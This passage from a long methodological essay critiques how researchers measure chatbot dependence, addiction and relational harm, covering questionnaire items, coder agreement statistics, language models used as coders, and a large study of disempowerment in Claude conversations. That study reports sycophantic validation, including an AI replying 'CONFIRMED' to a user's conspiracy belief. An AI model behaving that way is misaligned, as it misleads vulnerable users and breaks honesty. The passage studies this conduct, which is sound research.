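| "I often use ChatGPT involuntarily" | Loss of control | An employee whose manager requires it |
| "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" | Loss of control | A student who has no other tutor |
| "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" | Attachment, or seeing the system as human | Someone who enjoys talking to it |
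| "I would feel uncomfortable without ChatGPT" | Distress at losing access | A programmer with a deadline |
| "My life is filled with conversations with ChatGPT" | Amount of use | A translator who works with it all day |
| "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information" | Preference | Someone who finds it faster than a search engine |

Two of the six items cover loss of control and none covers harm, so the other four fall outside this definition. Two people with little in common could get the same score, such as a lonely user who thinks of ChatGPT as a friend, talks to it all day and would be upset to lose it, and a programmer who keeps it open all day to look everything up and would be annoyed to lose it.

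Long, Wang and Zhang instead define dependence as intensive use of tools and services that people need for their daily activities and goals. Under this definition, an item about the amount of use belongs on the scale, but the item about friendship still does not. None of the six items covers needing a chatbot before making a decision, which D116 mentioned first.

Sorting items takes judgment. Dagnino and colleagues count discomfort without ChatGPT as a sign of emotional attachment, but an addiction researcher would probably call it withdrawal. At least two people should therefore sort the items separately before comparing their results.

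### What 37 studies mean by dependence

The six items appear in a scoping review of research on problematic AI use, published in July 2026. Dagnino and colleagues searched two databases in July 2025 and kept 37 peer-reviewed studies out of 1,664 records. The review therefore misses a year of research in a field where much of the work is recent, since 21 of the 37 studies dated from 2025. It also does not include the survey that D116 answered. Seventeen of the studies came from China, and 20 sampled college or university students. Most of the 37 collected data at a single point in time.

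Dagnino and colleagues sorted the definitions into three strands. The largest treats the problem as compulsive use or a behavioural addiction, with signs such as failed attempts to stop. Another covers cognitive overreliance, where people hand over thinking they should do themselves. The third covers emotional dependence, such as a bond with a companion chatbot.

About two thirds of the studies say they investigate dependence, but they use the word to mean different things. One study from 2025 states that AI dependency is now recognised as a form of behavioural addiction. Another from the same year says dependence generally doesn't reach the severity of addiction. Eight studies give no explicit definition.

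### How often the items match the definition

For most of the studies, Dagnino and colleagues compared the definition with what the items asked. Their results can be counted as follows:

| Definition used in the study | Entries | Items match | Items fit another strand | Items mixed, unclear or not retrievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Cognitive overreliance | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
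| Emotional dependence | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The 29 entries represent 26 studies. Two studies appear under two definitions each, and one appears twice under compulsive use because its items fit two strands. Of the remaining 11 studies, five are in a separate row for undefined concepts and six are not in the comparison.

The items match the definition in 10 of 29 entries. Even if all eight entries in the last column turned out to match, 11 would not. In seven of those 11, the researchers defined the problem as overreliance or emotional dependence but asked about addiction. For example, one study of adolescents described dependence partly in emotional terms but measured it with an adapted smartphone addiction scale. If lonely adolescents score high on such a scale, we can't tell from the score whether they have trouble putting the chatbot down or are attached to it.

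The one-in-six figure for emotional dependence probably overstates the problem. As Dagnino and colleagues point out, the compulsive-use strand is a theory of what is wrong, while the other two strands describe aspects of use that can accompany it. Some researchers include distress at losing access in their definition of emotional dependence, so an item about withdrawal is a reasonable choice for them.

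The sorting is also uncertain. Two reviewers agreed almost perfectly on which abstracts to screen in (kappa of .95 on 100 abstracts), but the review reports no agreement figure for the content of the items. One study appears under both compulsive and emotional items in the comparison, but only under emotional items in the later discussion. Leaving out its compulsive-use entry would change 7 of 16 to 6 of 15. The general finding would hold after a few changes like this, but the fractions are only approximate.

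Items that don't match a construct's definition can also produce misleading findings. Two studies found that students with more confidence in their academic ability relied more on AI, the opposite of what one would expect. According to the review, the researchers in one of these studies had confused students' confidence in themselves with their belief that AI was effective. In another study, researchers tested whether dependence correlated with anxiety over AI, but the items for the two overlapped, which guaranteed some correlation.

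### Scales borrowed from other addictions

Many of the mismatches arise because researchers reuse scales written for other subjects. They have adapted scales for social media, smartphones, mobile apps and computers, usually by changing the name of the technology. Marriott and Pitardi's study of AI friendship apps included seven items from a fast-food addiction scale. Another team studied social chatbots with a scale of compulsive smartphone use and did not report adapting it.

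Borrowing items from existing scales saves time, and some may transfer well. For example, failing to cut down on chatbot use is the same kind of difficulty as failing to cut down on smartphone use. But a questionnaire adapted from a fast-food scale may not cover whether people believe what a chatbot tells them, because the original had no need for such an item. Dagnino and colleagues argue that addiction criteria are poorly suited to detecting a preference for AI over human company, and that researchers who start from those criteria assume that AI use resembles gambling or gaming when they should test whether it does.

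Researchers also borrow scales from within the field. The scale of Dependence on AI, a questionnaire for university students, has five components, including the need to maintain an up-to-date image and the fear of personal obsolescence. These two sound more like worries about falling behind than like dependence, and a person could have them without ever using a chatbot. Five later studies used the scale, most of them to measure compulsive use.

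The problem has continued since the review. Liu, Zhuang and Wang (2026) cite it in *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* and distinguish dependence from addiction. They define dependence as maladaptive cognitive offloading, which means habitually leaving core thinking to a tool until one's own abilities suffer. But the outcome in their model also includes emotional reliance, which is not part of that definition.

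### The dispute over "ChatGPT addiction"

Some psychologists think that borrowing the criteria for substance use disorders has produced scales for a disorder that has not been shown to exist. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, count at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on these criteria. They argue that a behaviour should be called addictive only if there is convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment (no longer being able to manage work, study or relationships properly). They find that research on chatbots lacks such evidence, and warn that the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

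This claim is about missing evidence and is easy to overstate. The Romanian newspaper Bursa (2025) reported it under the headline "Study: AI chatbots are not addictive". A lack of good studies is a reason to withhold the label "addiction", but it doesn't show that no users are addicted.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, answer the criticism with users' own accounts. They searched 14 Reddit forums for posts and comments written between the release of ChatGPT and April 2025, and analysed 334 that they judged relevant. They distinguish three types:

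- Escapist Roleplay (125 entries), in which users become immersed in fictional worlds that they create with the chatbot. One user described spending whole days on characters and stories, at the expense of schoolwork.
- Pseudosocial Companion (86 entries), in which users become attached to a chatbot as if it were a real person and often put it before human relationships.
- Epistemic Rabbit Hole (13 entries), in which users compulsively ask open-ended questions, to the detriment of their well-being and tasks.

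That leaves 110 entries without a type. Shen and colleagues attribute all three types to users being able to get exactly what they want with very little effort, a mechanism they call the "AI genie" in the title.

The types are useful for checking questionnaires. Pseudosocial Companion resembles emotional dependence, but the most common type, Escapist Roleplay, has no strand of its own in the scoping review. None of Long, Wang and Zhang's six items mentions stories or characters, so a scale of such items might give a committed roleplayer a fairly low score.

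### What self-selected accounts can show

Of the 334 entries, 197 reported symptoms. The coders found conflict with other activities in 63 of these, failed attempts to cut down in 45 and withdrawal in 38. One user kept deleting the app and reinstalling it, felt physical pain when doing anything else, and found relief only in chatting. If this account is accurate, it shows the impaired control and distress that the critics asked for. Some people probably do have a serious problem with chatbots.

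The accounts can't show how common the problem is. Shen and colleagues chose forums and search terms for their connection with addiction, and people who used chatbots heavily without any trouble had little reason to post there. The three coders at first disagreed mostly about entries that discussed addiction in general, so they kept only self-reports of addiction. This raised their agreement from .69 to .78 on a version of kappa for several coders, but it also meant that everyone in the sample already considered themselves addicted.

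It is also unclear how much of the trouble began with the chatbot. Twenty-two entries from roleplayers mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, fantasizing so excessive that it interferes with daily life. One of these users had struggled with it for a long time before the app made it more intense. A clinician might see the chatbot as a new outlet for an existing problem and treat the daydreaming.

The match between the users' symptoms and addiction theory is weaker evidence than it looks. Shen and colleagues drew most of their symptom codes from the components model of the psychologist Mark Griffiths, which lists six features of addiction:

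- salience, when the activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour
- tolerance, when the person needs more of it for the same effect
- mood modification, when the person uses it to change how they feel
- withdrawal, when stopping brings on negative emotions
- conflict, when it interferes with other parts of life
- relapse, when attempts to cut down fail

Coders who look for these features in accounts of addiction will tend to find them, but the codebook did not determine everything. Difficulty managing emotions, which isn't in Griffiths's model, appeared in 47 entries, more than relapse did. Shen and colleagues also did not find tolerance in the usual sense of needing more and more time, although the viewpoint paper *Can ChatGPT be addictive?* names increased tolerance as one way ChatGPT use resembles addiction.

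Some researchers suggest that tolerance may take another form with chatbots, in which people open more conversations and use the system for a wider range of tasks. This seems a mistake, because people find more uses for any good tool as they learn to use it, and this definition would treat that learning as a symptom.

The best evidence that the types differ in kind would be that they respond to different remedies. Among the entries that reported trying to make real connections with people, doing so helped in all four Pseudosocial Companion entries and in none of the three Escapist Roleplay entries. With four successes among seven entries, chance alone would put all four in the companion group once in 35 times. This is suggestive, but the researchers looked at several remedies, and the largest contrast among several will often be this strong by chance.

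Shen and colleagues conclude that chatbot addiction is a distinct behavioural phenomenon. The accounts show only that some users describe real harm and loss of control. To test the conclusion, clinicians could recruit heavy users without mentioning addiction, assess how well they function, and find out whether an existing diagnosis explains the difficulties of those who struggle.

### Heavy use that counts as a symptom

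Salience and tolerance are especially hard to interpret because enthusiasm also produces them. A novelist halfway through a book may think about it constantly and want more time for it. Conflict and relapse are easier to interpret because a person who reports them is describing a problem.

In *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025) studied 2,761 adolescents in Spain using the two most popular scales of problematic social media use. Adolescents who scored higher on withdrawal, conflict, relapse and mood modification were more depressed, anxious and lonely, and less satisfied with life. Those who scored higher on salience and tolerance were less depressed, less lonely and more satisfied with life. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) draws the conclusion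 in its title from an international survey of school-aged children.

The reversed signs in the Spanish results call for caution. Answers to all six items of the Bergen scale, one of the two used, tend to rise and fall together. When a statistical model estimates separate associations for closely related scores, one of the estimates can change sign. The result might mean only that, among adolescents with equally severe conflict and withdrawal, the more preoccupied ones felt better. Even so, a scale that adds preoccupation to conflict as if both were equally bad would be misleading.

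The scoring rule can make this worse. The Bergen Facebook scale has one item per component, and a common rule classifies a person as addicted if they score at least 3 out of 5 on four of the six items. Someone who thinks about the activity a lot, wants more of it and uses it to cheer up could already meet three of the four, and a score of 3 on the conflict item would then be enough to classify them as addicted. Several AI studies in the scoping review used a version of this scale.

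### The offline friend addiction scale

In *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020) took items from four scales of social media use and replaced "Facebook" or "social media" with "spending time with friends". They then gave the 37 resulting items to 807 people recruited through British universities and followed the field's usual steps for validating a scale.

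The scale's scores were stable over four weeks, with correlations between .72 and .86, and were related to personality and risk-taking in plausible ways. Under the liberal scoring rule, participants counted as addicted to their friends if they answered 3 ("neither agree nor disagree") or higher on at least 19 items, and 69% met this threshold.

The scores on individual items explain the 69%. "My friends know a lot about me" averaged 3.88 out of 5, while the item about friends harming one's job or studies averaged 1.97. The typical participant, with an average social life, reached the threshold on about 22 of the 37 items, which was enough for a diagnosis.

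According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, the term "Internet Addiction Disorder" reportedly goes back to satirical criteria that the psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg posted online in 1995.

Defenders of addiction scales have some good answers to the friend study. Only five of the 807 participants qualified as addicted under a strict rule that required a 3 or higher on every item, so much of the absurdity comes from the cut-off. The original scales can also give believable results. *Social Networking Sites and Addiction* (Kuss and Griffiths, 2017) cites a nationally representative Hungarian study in which 4.5% of 5,961 adolescents were at risk according to a Bergen scale. Changing the subject of a scale doesn't always produce nonsense either. In another satirical study, which Satchell and colleagues themselves mention, regular players of Star Wars card games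 did not qualify as addicts.

A stricter cut-off would solve only part of the problem, because on a scale where most items describe ordinary sociability, some of the highest scorers would simply be very sociable. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* takes a more useful approach. It treats the friend study as a reason to distrust diagnoses based on adapted and unvalidated criteria, and tests for a symptom directly. If people were addicted to social networking sites, a week of restricted use should increase their desire to use them. It did not, although the effects on mood were mixed.

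The criticism does not depend on chatbots being as good for people as friends are, because the items would give much the same result either way. Dagnino and colleagues recommend that new scales of AI dependence ask about the amount of use separately from impairment and distress, since much of what researchers call dependence may be sensible delegation, like using a calculator. A questionnaire could ask people when they last had to do without ChatGPT, what they were unable to do, and whether they could have done it before they started using it, instead of asking whether they would feel uncomfortable without it. A programmer with a deadline and a lonely user would probably answer these questions differently.

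## Testing whether coders agree when they classify conversations

A coding scheme depends on someone reading a conversation and deciding which labels apply, whereas a questionnaire asks people to describe themselves. If two coders can't agree on which messages show emotional dependence, a count of those messages depends on who did the coding. Low agreement is a reason to doubt a code, but high agreement doesn't make it valid.

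### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of decisions on which coders gave the same label. Suppose two coders read 1,000 turns (single messages in a conversation) and mark the ones that show dependence. Each coder marks 20 turns, and 10 of those turns are marked by both.

| | B marks the turn | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A marks the turn | 10 | 10 |
| A does not | 10 | 970 |

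The two coders agree on 980 of the 1,000 turns, or 98%. But they agree on only 10 of the 30 turns that at least one of them marked. The other 970 agreements are on turns that neither had any reason to mark.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how often the coders would agree if each marked the same number of turns at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two coders who each mark 2% of turns at random will both mark a turn with probability .02 × .02 and both leave it unmarked with probability .98 × .98, so pₑ is .9608. Kappa is then (.98 − .9608) / (1 − .9608), or about .49. If the coders had marked none of the same turns, raw agreement would still be 96%, but kappa would be slightly below zero.

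Krippendorff's alpha does the same job with disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is how often pairs of labels for the same turn differ, and Dₑ is how often they would differ if all the labels were shuffled at random. In the example, Dₒ is .02 and Dₑ is about .039, so alpha is also about .49. Researchers often prefer alpha because it works with any number of coders, even if the number varies between transcripts.

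Raw agreement and alpha can differ widely in real data. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) coded texts from 14 political science studies. They agreed 88% of the time on whether a text was about fiscal policy and 90% of the time on whether it raised commercial issues. Alpha was .734 for fiscal policy but only .372 for commercial issues, which were much rarer.

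Some researchers treat low kappas on very common or very rare codes as an artifact of the statistic. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion and sycophancy in voice conversations, compared a language model's codes with one researcher's. The two agreed on sycophancy in 94.7% of cases, with a kappa of .64. For some other codes, kappa was zero, negative or impossible to calculate despite high agreement. The study therefore also reports an adjusted kappa, which was .90 for sycophancy. For a yes-or-no code, the adjusted kappa equals 2pₒ − 1, where pₒ is the proportion of cases in which the coders agree.

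This adjustment assumes that chance agreement is always 50%, however rare the code is. In the worked example it gives .96, although each coder missed half of what the other marked. A kappa near zero on a very rare code means that the data can't show the coders are reliable, though it doesn't prove they are careless, since a few labels can change kappa a lot. The adjusted figure makes this lack of evidence hard to notice, and the simplest remedy is to publish the four counts.

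### The Taxonomy of Relational Risks

The Taxonomy of Relational Risks, which Nguyen and colleagues published in November 2026, is one of the better-documented coding schemes in this field. It includes 14 behaviours and 35 codes for relational harms, which range from sadness to divorce. Its 114 transcripts came from 110 users and contained 12,726 user turns.

Three to five coders read each transcript independently and could give a turn several codes. A code stayed in the final data only if a majority supported it. The researchers correctly calculated agreement from the labels the coders gave before reaching consensus. The coders were co-authors who had practised on five transcripts together, so outsiders might agree less.

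These are the results for the 14 behaviours. The last column gives the best score, from 0 to 1, that any language model detector achieved.

| Behaviour | Instances | Transcripts | Alpha | Raw agreement | Best detector (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares private life | 608 | 35 | .710 | 92.5% | .848 |
| Treats AI as genuine companion | 457 | 58 | .725 | 86.9% | .700 |
| Trusts AI's personal advice | 201 | 22 | .797 | 84.5% | .912 |
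| Emotional dependence | 178 | 16 | .785 | 82.4% | .784 |
| Emotional deference | 87 | 13 | .803 | 83.9% | .931 |
| Distress when AI leaves its role | 42 | 8 | .743 | 88.1% | .773 |
| Emotional contagion | 32 | 9 | .760 | 72.2% | .909 |
| Distress about losing the AI | 27 | 2 | .687 | 71.7% | .955 |
| AI as part of identity | 26 | 3 | .764 | 71.4% | .909 |
| Distress after conflict | 24 | 6 | .583 | 72.3% | .778 |
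| Exclusivity claims | 16 | 5 | .712 | 67.0% | .957 |
| Feels less alone | 7 | 4 | .817 | 76.3% | 1.000 |
| No need to talk to others | 5 | 5 | .663 | 58.5% | .000 |
| Compulsive return | 1 | 1 | .531 | 56.2% | .000 |

The researchers could estimate alpha for 36 codes, and it was at least .60 for 34 of them. This is good for judgments of this kind. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts who rated conversations for conflict resolution and project management reached kappas of only .45 to .64, even after several rounds of calibration.

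The figures for the common codes are more trustworthy than those for the rare ones. If four coders read a long transcript and only one turn in it receives a certain code, alpha is 1 when all four mark that turn, about .67 when three do, and about .33 when two do. One coder's reading of one message thus changes alpha by about .33. Eight of the harm codes have a single confirmed instance. One of these is "divorce", and its alpha of .662 is about what would result if three of four coders marked one turn.

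Thirteen harm codes, including depression, isolation and social exclusion, never occurred, so we don't know whether coders can apply them consistently. Their absence doesn't show these harms are negligible. If a given harm appeared in 2.5% of such transcripts, a sample of 114 would still contain no cases of it about one time in 18. Isolation also happens mostly outside the chat, where coders can't see it.

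### A puzzle in the raw agreement figures

Nguyen and colleagues define raw agreement as the percentage of all present-or-absent decisions on which the coders gave the same label. The published percentages can't fit this definition, because the 56.2% for compulsive return would mean that coders disagreed on more than 5,000 turns about a behaviour they eventually confirmed only once.

The figures for "divorce", raw agreement of 33.3% and an alpha of .662, cannot both be right. Agreement of 33.3% means the coders disagreed on two thirds of decisions. With only two possible labels, chance disagreement can't be much above one half, so alpha would have to be negative. "Agreement" may have meant that all the coders of a turn gave the same label, which is harder to achieve, but even then, with at most five coders, alpha could not exceed about .5.

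The most likely explanation is that the percentages leave out turns that no coder marked, while alpha includes them. This would also explain why raw agreement falls as the codes get rarer, whereas in the worked example it rises. The paper says its appendix reports how many units each estimate is based on, but the table there lists confirmed instances, so readers can't check this explanation.

The median raw agreement of 76.5% is therefore not comparable with raw agreement in other studies, although this does not make the alphas wrong. A reader who compared the 76.5% with the 98% in the worked example would wrongly conclude that these coders did badly.

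### Whether the taxonomy separates behaviour from harm

Agreement on the two most common codes provides little evidence about overreliance. These codes, telling the AI about one's private life and treating it as a companion, make up 62% of all instances of behaviour. Someone who says "my parents have been fighting" to a companion app is using it for its purpose, and Nguyen and colleagues say that disclosure and companionship are not inherently harmful. So the finding that 63.2% of transcripts contain a relevant behaviour does not mean that 63.2% show overreliance.

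Coding behaviour separately from harm is the taxonomy's best idea, but it works only if the definitions don't overlap, and some do. The behaviour "emotional dependence" means relying on the AI for support, comfort or closeness, and includes expressing attachment to it. The harm "dependency" means relying on the AI for support, care or guidance, which becomes potentially problematic when excessive. Another harm, "attachment", means a bond that becomes associated with distress or loss of autonomy.

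Emotional dependence appeared together with harm about 25 times. Dependency was the harm in 11 of these pairings and attachment in five. A coder who has just marked a message as emotional dependence is likely to mark dependency too, so these pairings provide little evidence about what dependence leads to. One example of the dependency harm is a user who thanks a chatbot because talking to it brought some relief, which might show dependency or might only show that the user feels better.

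Other codes overlap too. When one user told Replika about his wife's infidelity, it asked for his name. The paper uses what appears to be the same angry reply from him to illustrate both a behaviour (distress when the AI leaves its role) and a harm (distress). Harm codes also overlap with each other, since "negative emotions" includes sadness, anger and loneliness, which each have their own code. The 117 recorded instances of harm may therefore come from noticeably fewer bad experiences.

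Counting pairings also favours common behaviours. Treating the AI as a companion had the most pairings with harm (27). Emotional deference, or letting the AI decide what one's feelings mean, had the fewest (20) of the five most common behaviours. But companionship had 457 instances and deference only 87, which works out to about 6 pairings per 100 instances for companionship and 23 for deference. If one of these behaviours is a warning sign, deference looks like the better candidate, although six of its pairings were with dependency and all 20 come from the 12 transcripts that contained any harm.

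A cleaner test would drop dependency and attachment from the list of harms, or require separate evidence for them, such as a missed shift at work. One group of coders could then mark behaviours and another could mark harms, without seeing each other's labels. At present the same people code both from the same turn. A coder who finds a conversation worrying may be more likely to mark both a behaviour and a harm, and this alone would make the two appear together.

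### Language models as coders

Coding 12,726 turns by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly have language models do this kind of work, including in studies of sycophancy that use the Social Sycophancy Scale. Nguyen and colleagues tested three open models (Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7) on detecting the 14 behaviours. They scored the models mainly by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged turns that have the code) with recall (the share of coded turns that the model flags). For 12 behaviours, at least one model was a satisfactory detector. No model found any instance of the other two, which were the rarest.

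"At least one" is a generous standard because the researchers tried 24 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning setting, and picked the best for each behaviour using the same data they report results on. With few examples, some combination will do well by luck, and the perfect score for "feels less alone" is based on at most seven instances.

The test was also easier than practical use would be, because one in five test turns was a real instance. The best detector for companionship had a precision of .626 and a recall of .791 in this test. In the full data, only about 36 turns in 1,000 carry the companionship code. If the detector made errors at the same rate there, it would find 28 of those 36 and wrongly flag about 114 others, so only one flag in five would be right. It might do much better, because half of the negative test turns were deliberately difficult, but the researchers warn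 that precision at natural rates is still unknown.

There is good evidence that recent models can follow a codebook about as well as people can. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 models the same instructions that the three of them had used. On the seven tasks where the humans agreed most, their average alpha with one another was .61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with them between .47 and .64. On the other seven tasks, the humans' average alpha was .28, and the same models' alphas with them ranged from .29 to .44. Models and people also tended to have difficulty with the same texts.

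Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much disagreement comes from unclear texts and rules and shouldn't automatically count as model error. When they rewrote one codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, human agreement rose from about .27 to .64, and most recent models improved too. The human coders had no training in the tasks, so a well-trained team would be a harder benchmark for models to match.

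Comparing a model with the average of several experts requires more care. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support replies on a quality called "Endorse" and reached a kappa of only .40, with a confidence interval from .04 to .64. Two language models reached .63 and .65 against the experts' average. This doesn't show that the models are better judges than the experts, as the paper points out, because averaging removes some of each expert's quirks and makes the average easier to match.

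Agreement between a model and a person also can't reveal an error that both make. If the codebook's rule is to count every "I love you" as attachment, a model and a person who both follow it carefully will classify a joking user as attached.

### Disempowerment potential in 1.5 million conversations

The largest study to rely on a language model as coder is the one by Sharma and colleagues, from January 2026. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the data were about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Since nobody can see from a chat what a person's real values are, the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment:

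| Potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI lets a minor factual error pass | The AI validates questionable beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information |
| Value judgment distortion | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI |
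| Action distortion | The user asks for direction on minor decisions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

There is also a level called "none". The reality distortion row mostly describes what the AI does, while the other two rows mostly describe what the user does. "Potential" is a weak word here. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a potential for disempowerment even when the doctor uses that power well.

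A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these for the three potentials and for four "amplifying factors", the researchers' term for attachment and the three other user attributes.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe forms of the other two potentials were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Severe vulnerability was much more common, at about one in 300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software development. The most common mechanism of reality distortion was sycophantic validation, as when Claude replied "CONFIRMED" to a user's belief in a conspiracy.

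The researchers also looked for signs that potential distortion had become actual, such as a user regretting that they had sent a message Claude wrote. They found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and action distortion in 0.018%, but no value judgment distortion. They think these rates are probably lower bounds, because people who regret something may not return to tell the chatbot.

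In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models, the users or a change in who gave feedback caused the rise. They also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Selecting its highest-scoring replies didn't much change how often such answers appeared.

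### Why "within one level" is weak evidence

To check Opus 4.5's ratings, Sharma and colleagues had one person rate 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. The model matched the person exactly in 74.29% of them and came within one severity level in 96.29%. The main text reports the second figure as "over 95%" and describes the agreement as high.

On a four-point scale, it is easy for a program to come within one level of a human's rating. If a human gave 80 ratings of "none", 10 of "mild", 7 of "moderate" and 3 of "severe", a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level in 97 of the 100 cases. A program that always answered "none" would be within one level in 90 cases and exactly right in 80. Both programs are useless because they answer without reading anything, and kappa is zero for both.

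The real validation set was probably less lopsided, because the researchers included extra conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe. But a conversation chosen for severe attachment may well be "none" on most of the other six scales, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 350 ratings were "none". Without that number, or a chance-corrected statistic, we can't tell how much better the model did than the program that always outputs "mild".

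The model's rating differed from the human's in 90 of the 350 cases, 77 of them by a single level. Some one-level errors also matter a great deal. Many of the study's results count conversations rated moderate or severe, so confusing "mild" with "moderate" changes whether a conversation is counted.

A weighted kappa would have been more informative. It corrects for chance and penalizes large errors more than small ones. With the usual squared weights, confusing "none" with "severe" counts nine times as much as confusing "none" with "mild". *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), a similar study, reports weighted kappas between .52 and .77 for six reviewers' ratings of user messages against reference labels.

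Even excellent agreement on 50 conversations would not be enough to confirm the rarest results. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or roughly 1% of those that passed the screening. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated 1% of harmless conversations as severe, those errors could account for nearly the whole figure, and a sample of 50 would more likely than not contain none of them. I don't think this happened, because the summaries of severe cases describe users who believed that intelligence agencies were stalking them, which is hard to mistake for something harmless, although a language model wrote those summaries too.

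Average agreement can hide classification errors. Authority projection was among the scales with the best exact agreement, but when the researchers looked at what the model had put in this category, the second most common pattern was users making the AI call them "Master", which is the reverse of what the category means.

The human labels also came from one person, so the validation can't detect systematic disagreement between raters about harm. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) found some of this disagreement in *PLURIHARMS*, where 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people lower ones. Such traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis allowed them to interact.

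### One model rating both cause and effect

Sharma and colleagues found a link between the amplifying factors and disempowerment potential. The link may well be real, but Opus 4.5 rated both, and using the same rater for both can produce a correlation in several ways.

The model may let its general impression of a conversation influence its separate ratings, as human raters do. If dependency and action distortion are unrelated, but a quarter of the variation in each set of ratings comes from how alarming the model finds the conversation overall, the two sets of ratings will correlate at .25.

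The same words may also count twice under these definitions. "I can't get through the day without asking you what to do" is evidence of both severe dependency and action distortion potential. D116, who felt a need to consult a chatbot before making decisions, could raise both ratings with one sentence. The researchers saw this risk and tried to limit it for authority projection by requiring that the user explicitly place the AI above themselves, so following its suggestions isn't enough. For action and value judgment distortion, they instructed the model to code both whenever both are present, which is often the case when somebody asks "should I do this?" about a moral matter. That is reasonable for describing conversations, but it means a correlation between the two partly reflects the instructions.

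Conversation length is another possible cause. A user has more chances to express attachment and to hand over a decision in a conversation of 200 messages than in one of five, so these behaviors would be associated even if no rater made a mistake.

The thumbs ratings are better evidence here because users supplied them. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs up more often than average, while conversations in which a user had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regretting it received one less often. The second result is roughly what one would expect if the model's label for actual action distortion identifies something real. But it covers only people who chose to give feedback, and a user who writes "you made me do stupid things" is likely to press thumbs down for the same reason that the model applies the label.

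### What independent ratings would add

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They say that their classifiers sometimes misclassify conversations, that the summaries were not always faithful to the transcripts, and that the results are not precise estimates. Their data cover only Claude, and they could not follow a user from one conversation to the next. Nguyen and colleagues report similar limits. Their users were English-speaking adults who volunteered their chats, and some had only short histories. They also note that a transcript can't establish a person's psychological state or what caused a harm.

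Independent ratings would improve both studies with little extra effort. In Sharma and colleagues' study, one model could rate dependency while people, or a model from another company, rated action distortion. If the correlation were .50 when one rater rated both and .20 when different raters rated them, most of the original association would come from the rating process. If it stayed near .50, a single model's general impression of each conversation would no longer explain it well.

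Separate raters would still read the same words, so it would help to separate the text as well. With users' consent, researchers could rate dependency from a user's conversations in March and action distortion from those in April. No sentence would then count toward both ratings, and researchers could see whether dependency comes first. Finding out whether the April decisions were bad for the user would still require measuring outcomes outside the conversations.

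## Testing factor structure with ratings of sycophancy

Coders can agree on how to apply five labels even if the labels name only two different things. Researchers usually run a factor analysis to find out how many things a set of labels or questionnaire items distinguishes.

Sycophancy is a good subject for it because researchers began with a theory of its parts and only later tested one. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, started from the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the self-image that a person wants to keep up in front of others. They define social sycophancy as preserving a user's face excessively, either by affirming the user or by avoiding any challenge, and they name five ways of doing it:

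- emotional validation, which means offering reassurance and empathy without criticism
- moral endorsement, as when a chatbot tells people they did nothing wrong after a Reddit forum has judged that they did
- indirect language, such as hedging where a firm recommendation would help
- indirect action, such as suggesting breathing exercises to somebody who should leave a toxic relationship
- accepting framing, as when someone who was nearly hit by a car asks how to become more fearless and simply gets tips

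Under the heading "Construct Validity", Cheng and colleagues report that three annotators agreed well on each label (kappa of at least .63) and that GPT-4o, which did most of the labelling, agreed with the majority. This agreement is evidence that the labels are reliable, but not that they measure different things. A reply such as "anyone would have done the same" seems to offer both validation and endorsement. The data could not have shown whether all five labels are distinct, because the researchers measured moral endorsement on different prompts from the other four.

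*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026), a later version of the work, dropped indirect action and published scores for 11 language models. The correlations given here are calculated from those scores. On open-ended requests for advice, indirectness and framing correlate at about .93 across models, while validation is almost unrelated to either. This would suit the theory, since hedging and accepting a framing are both ways to avoid a challenge. But on posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, framing correlates at .84 with validation and only .35 with indirectness. Without one model, Gemini, the .84 falls to about .23. Eleven models are too few to show how many dimensions there are.

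### Factor analysis with four items

Suppose 300 people each rate a chatbot on four items, and the ratings correlate like this:

| | Agreed | Took the user's side | Flattered | Praised lavishly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
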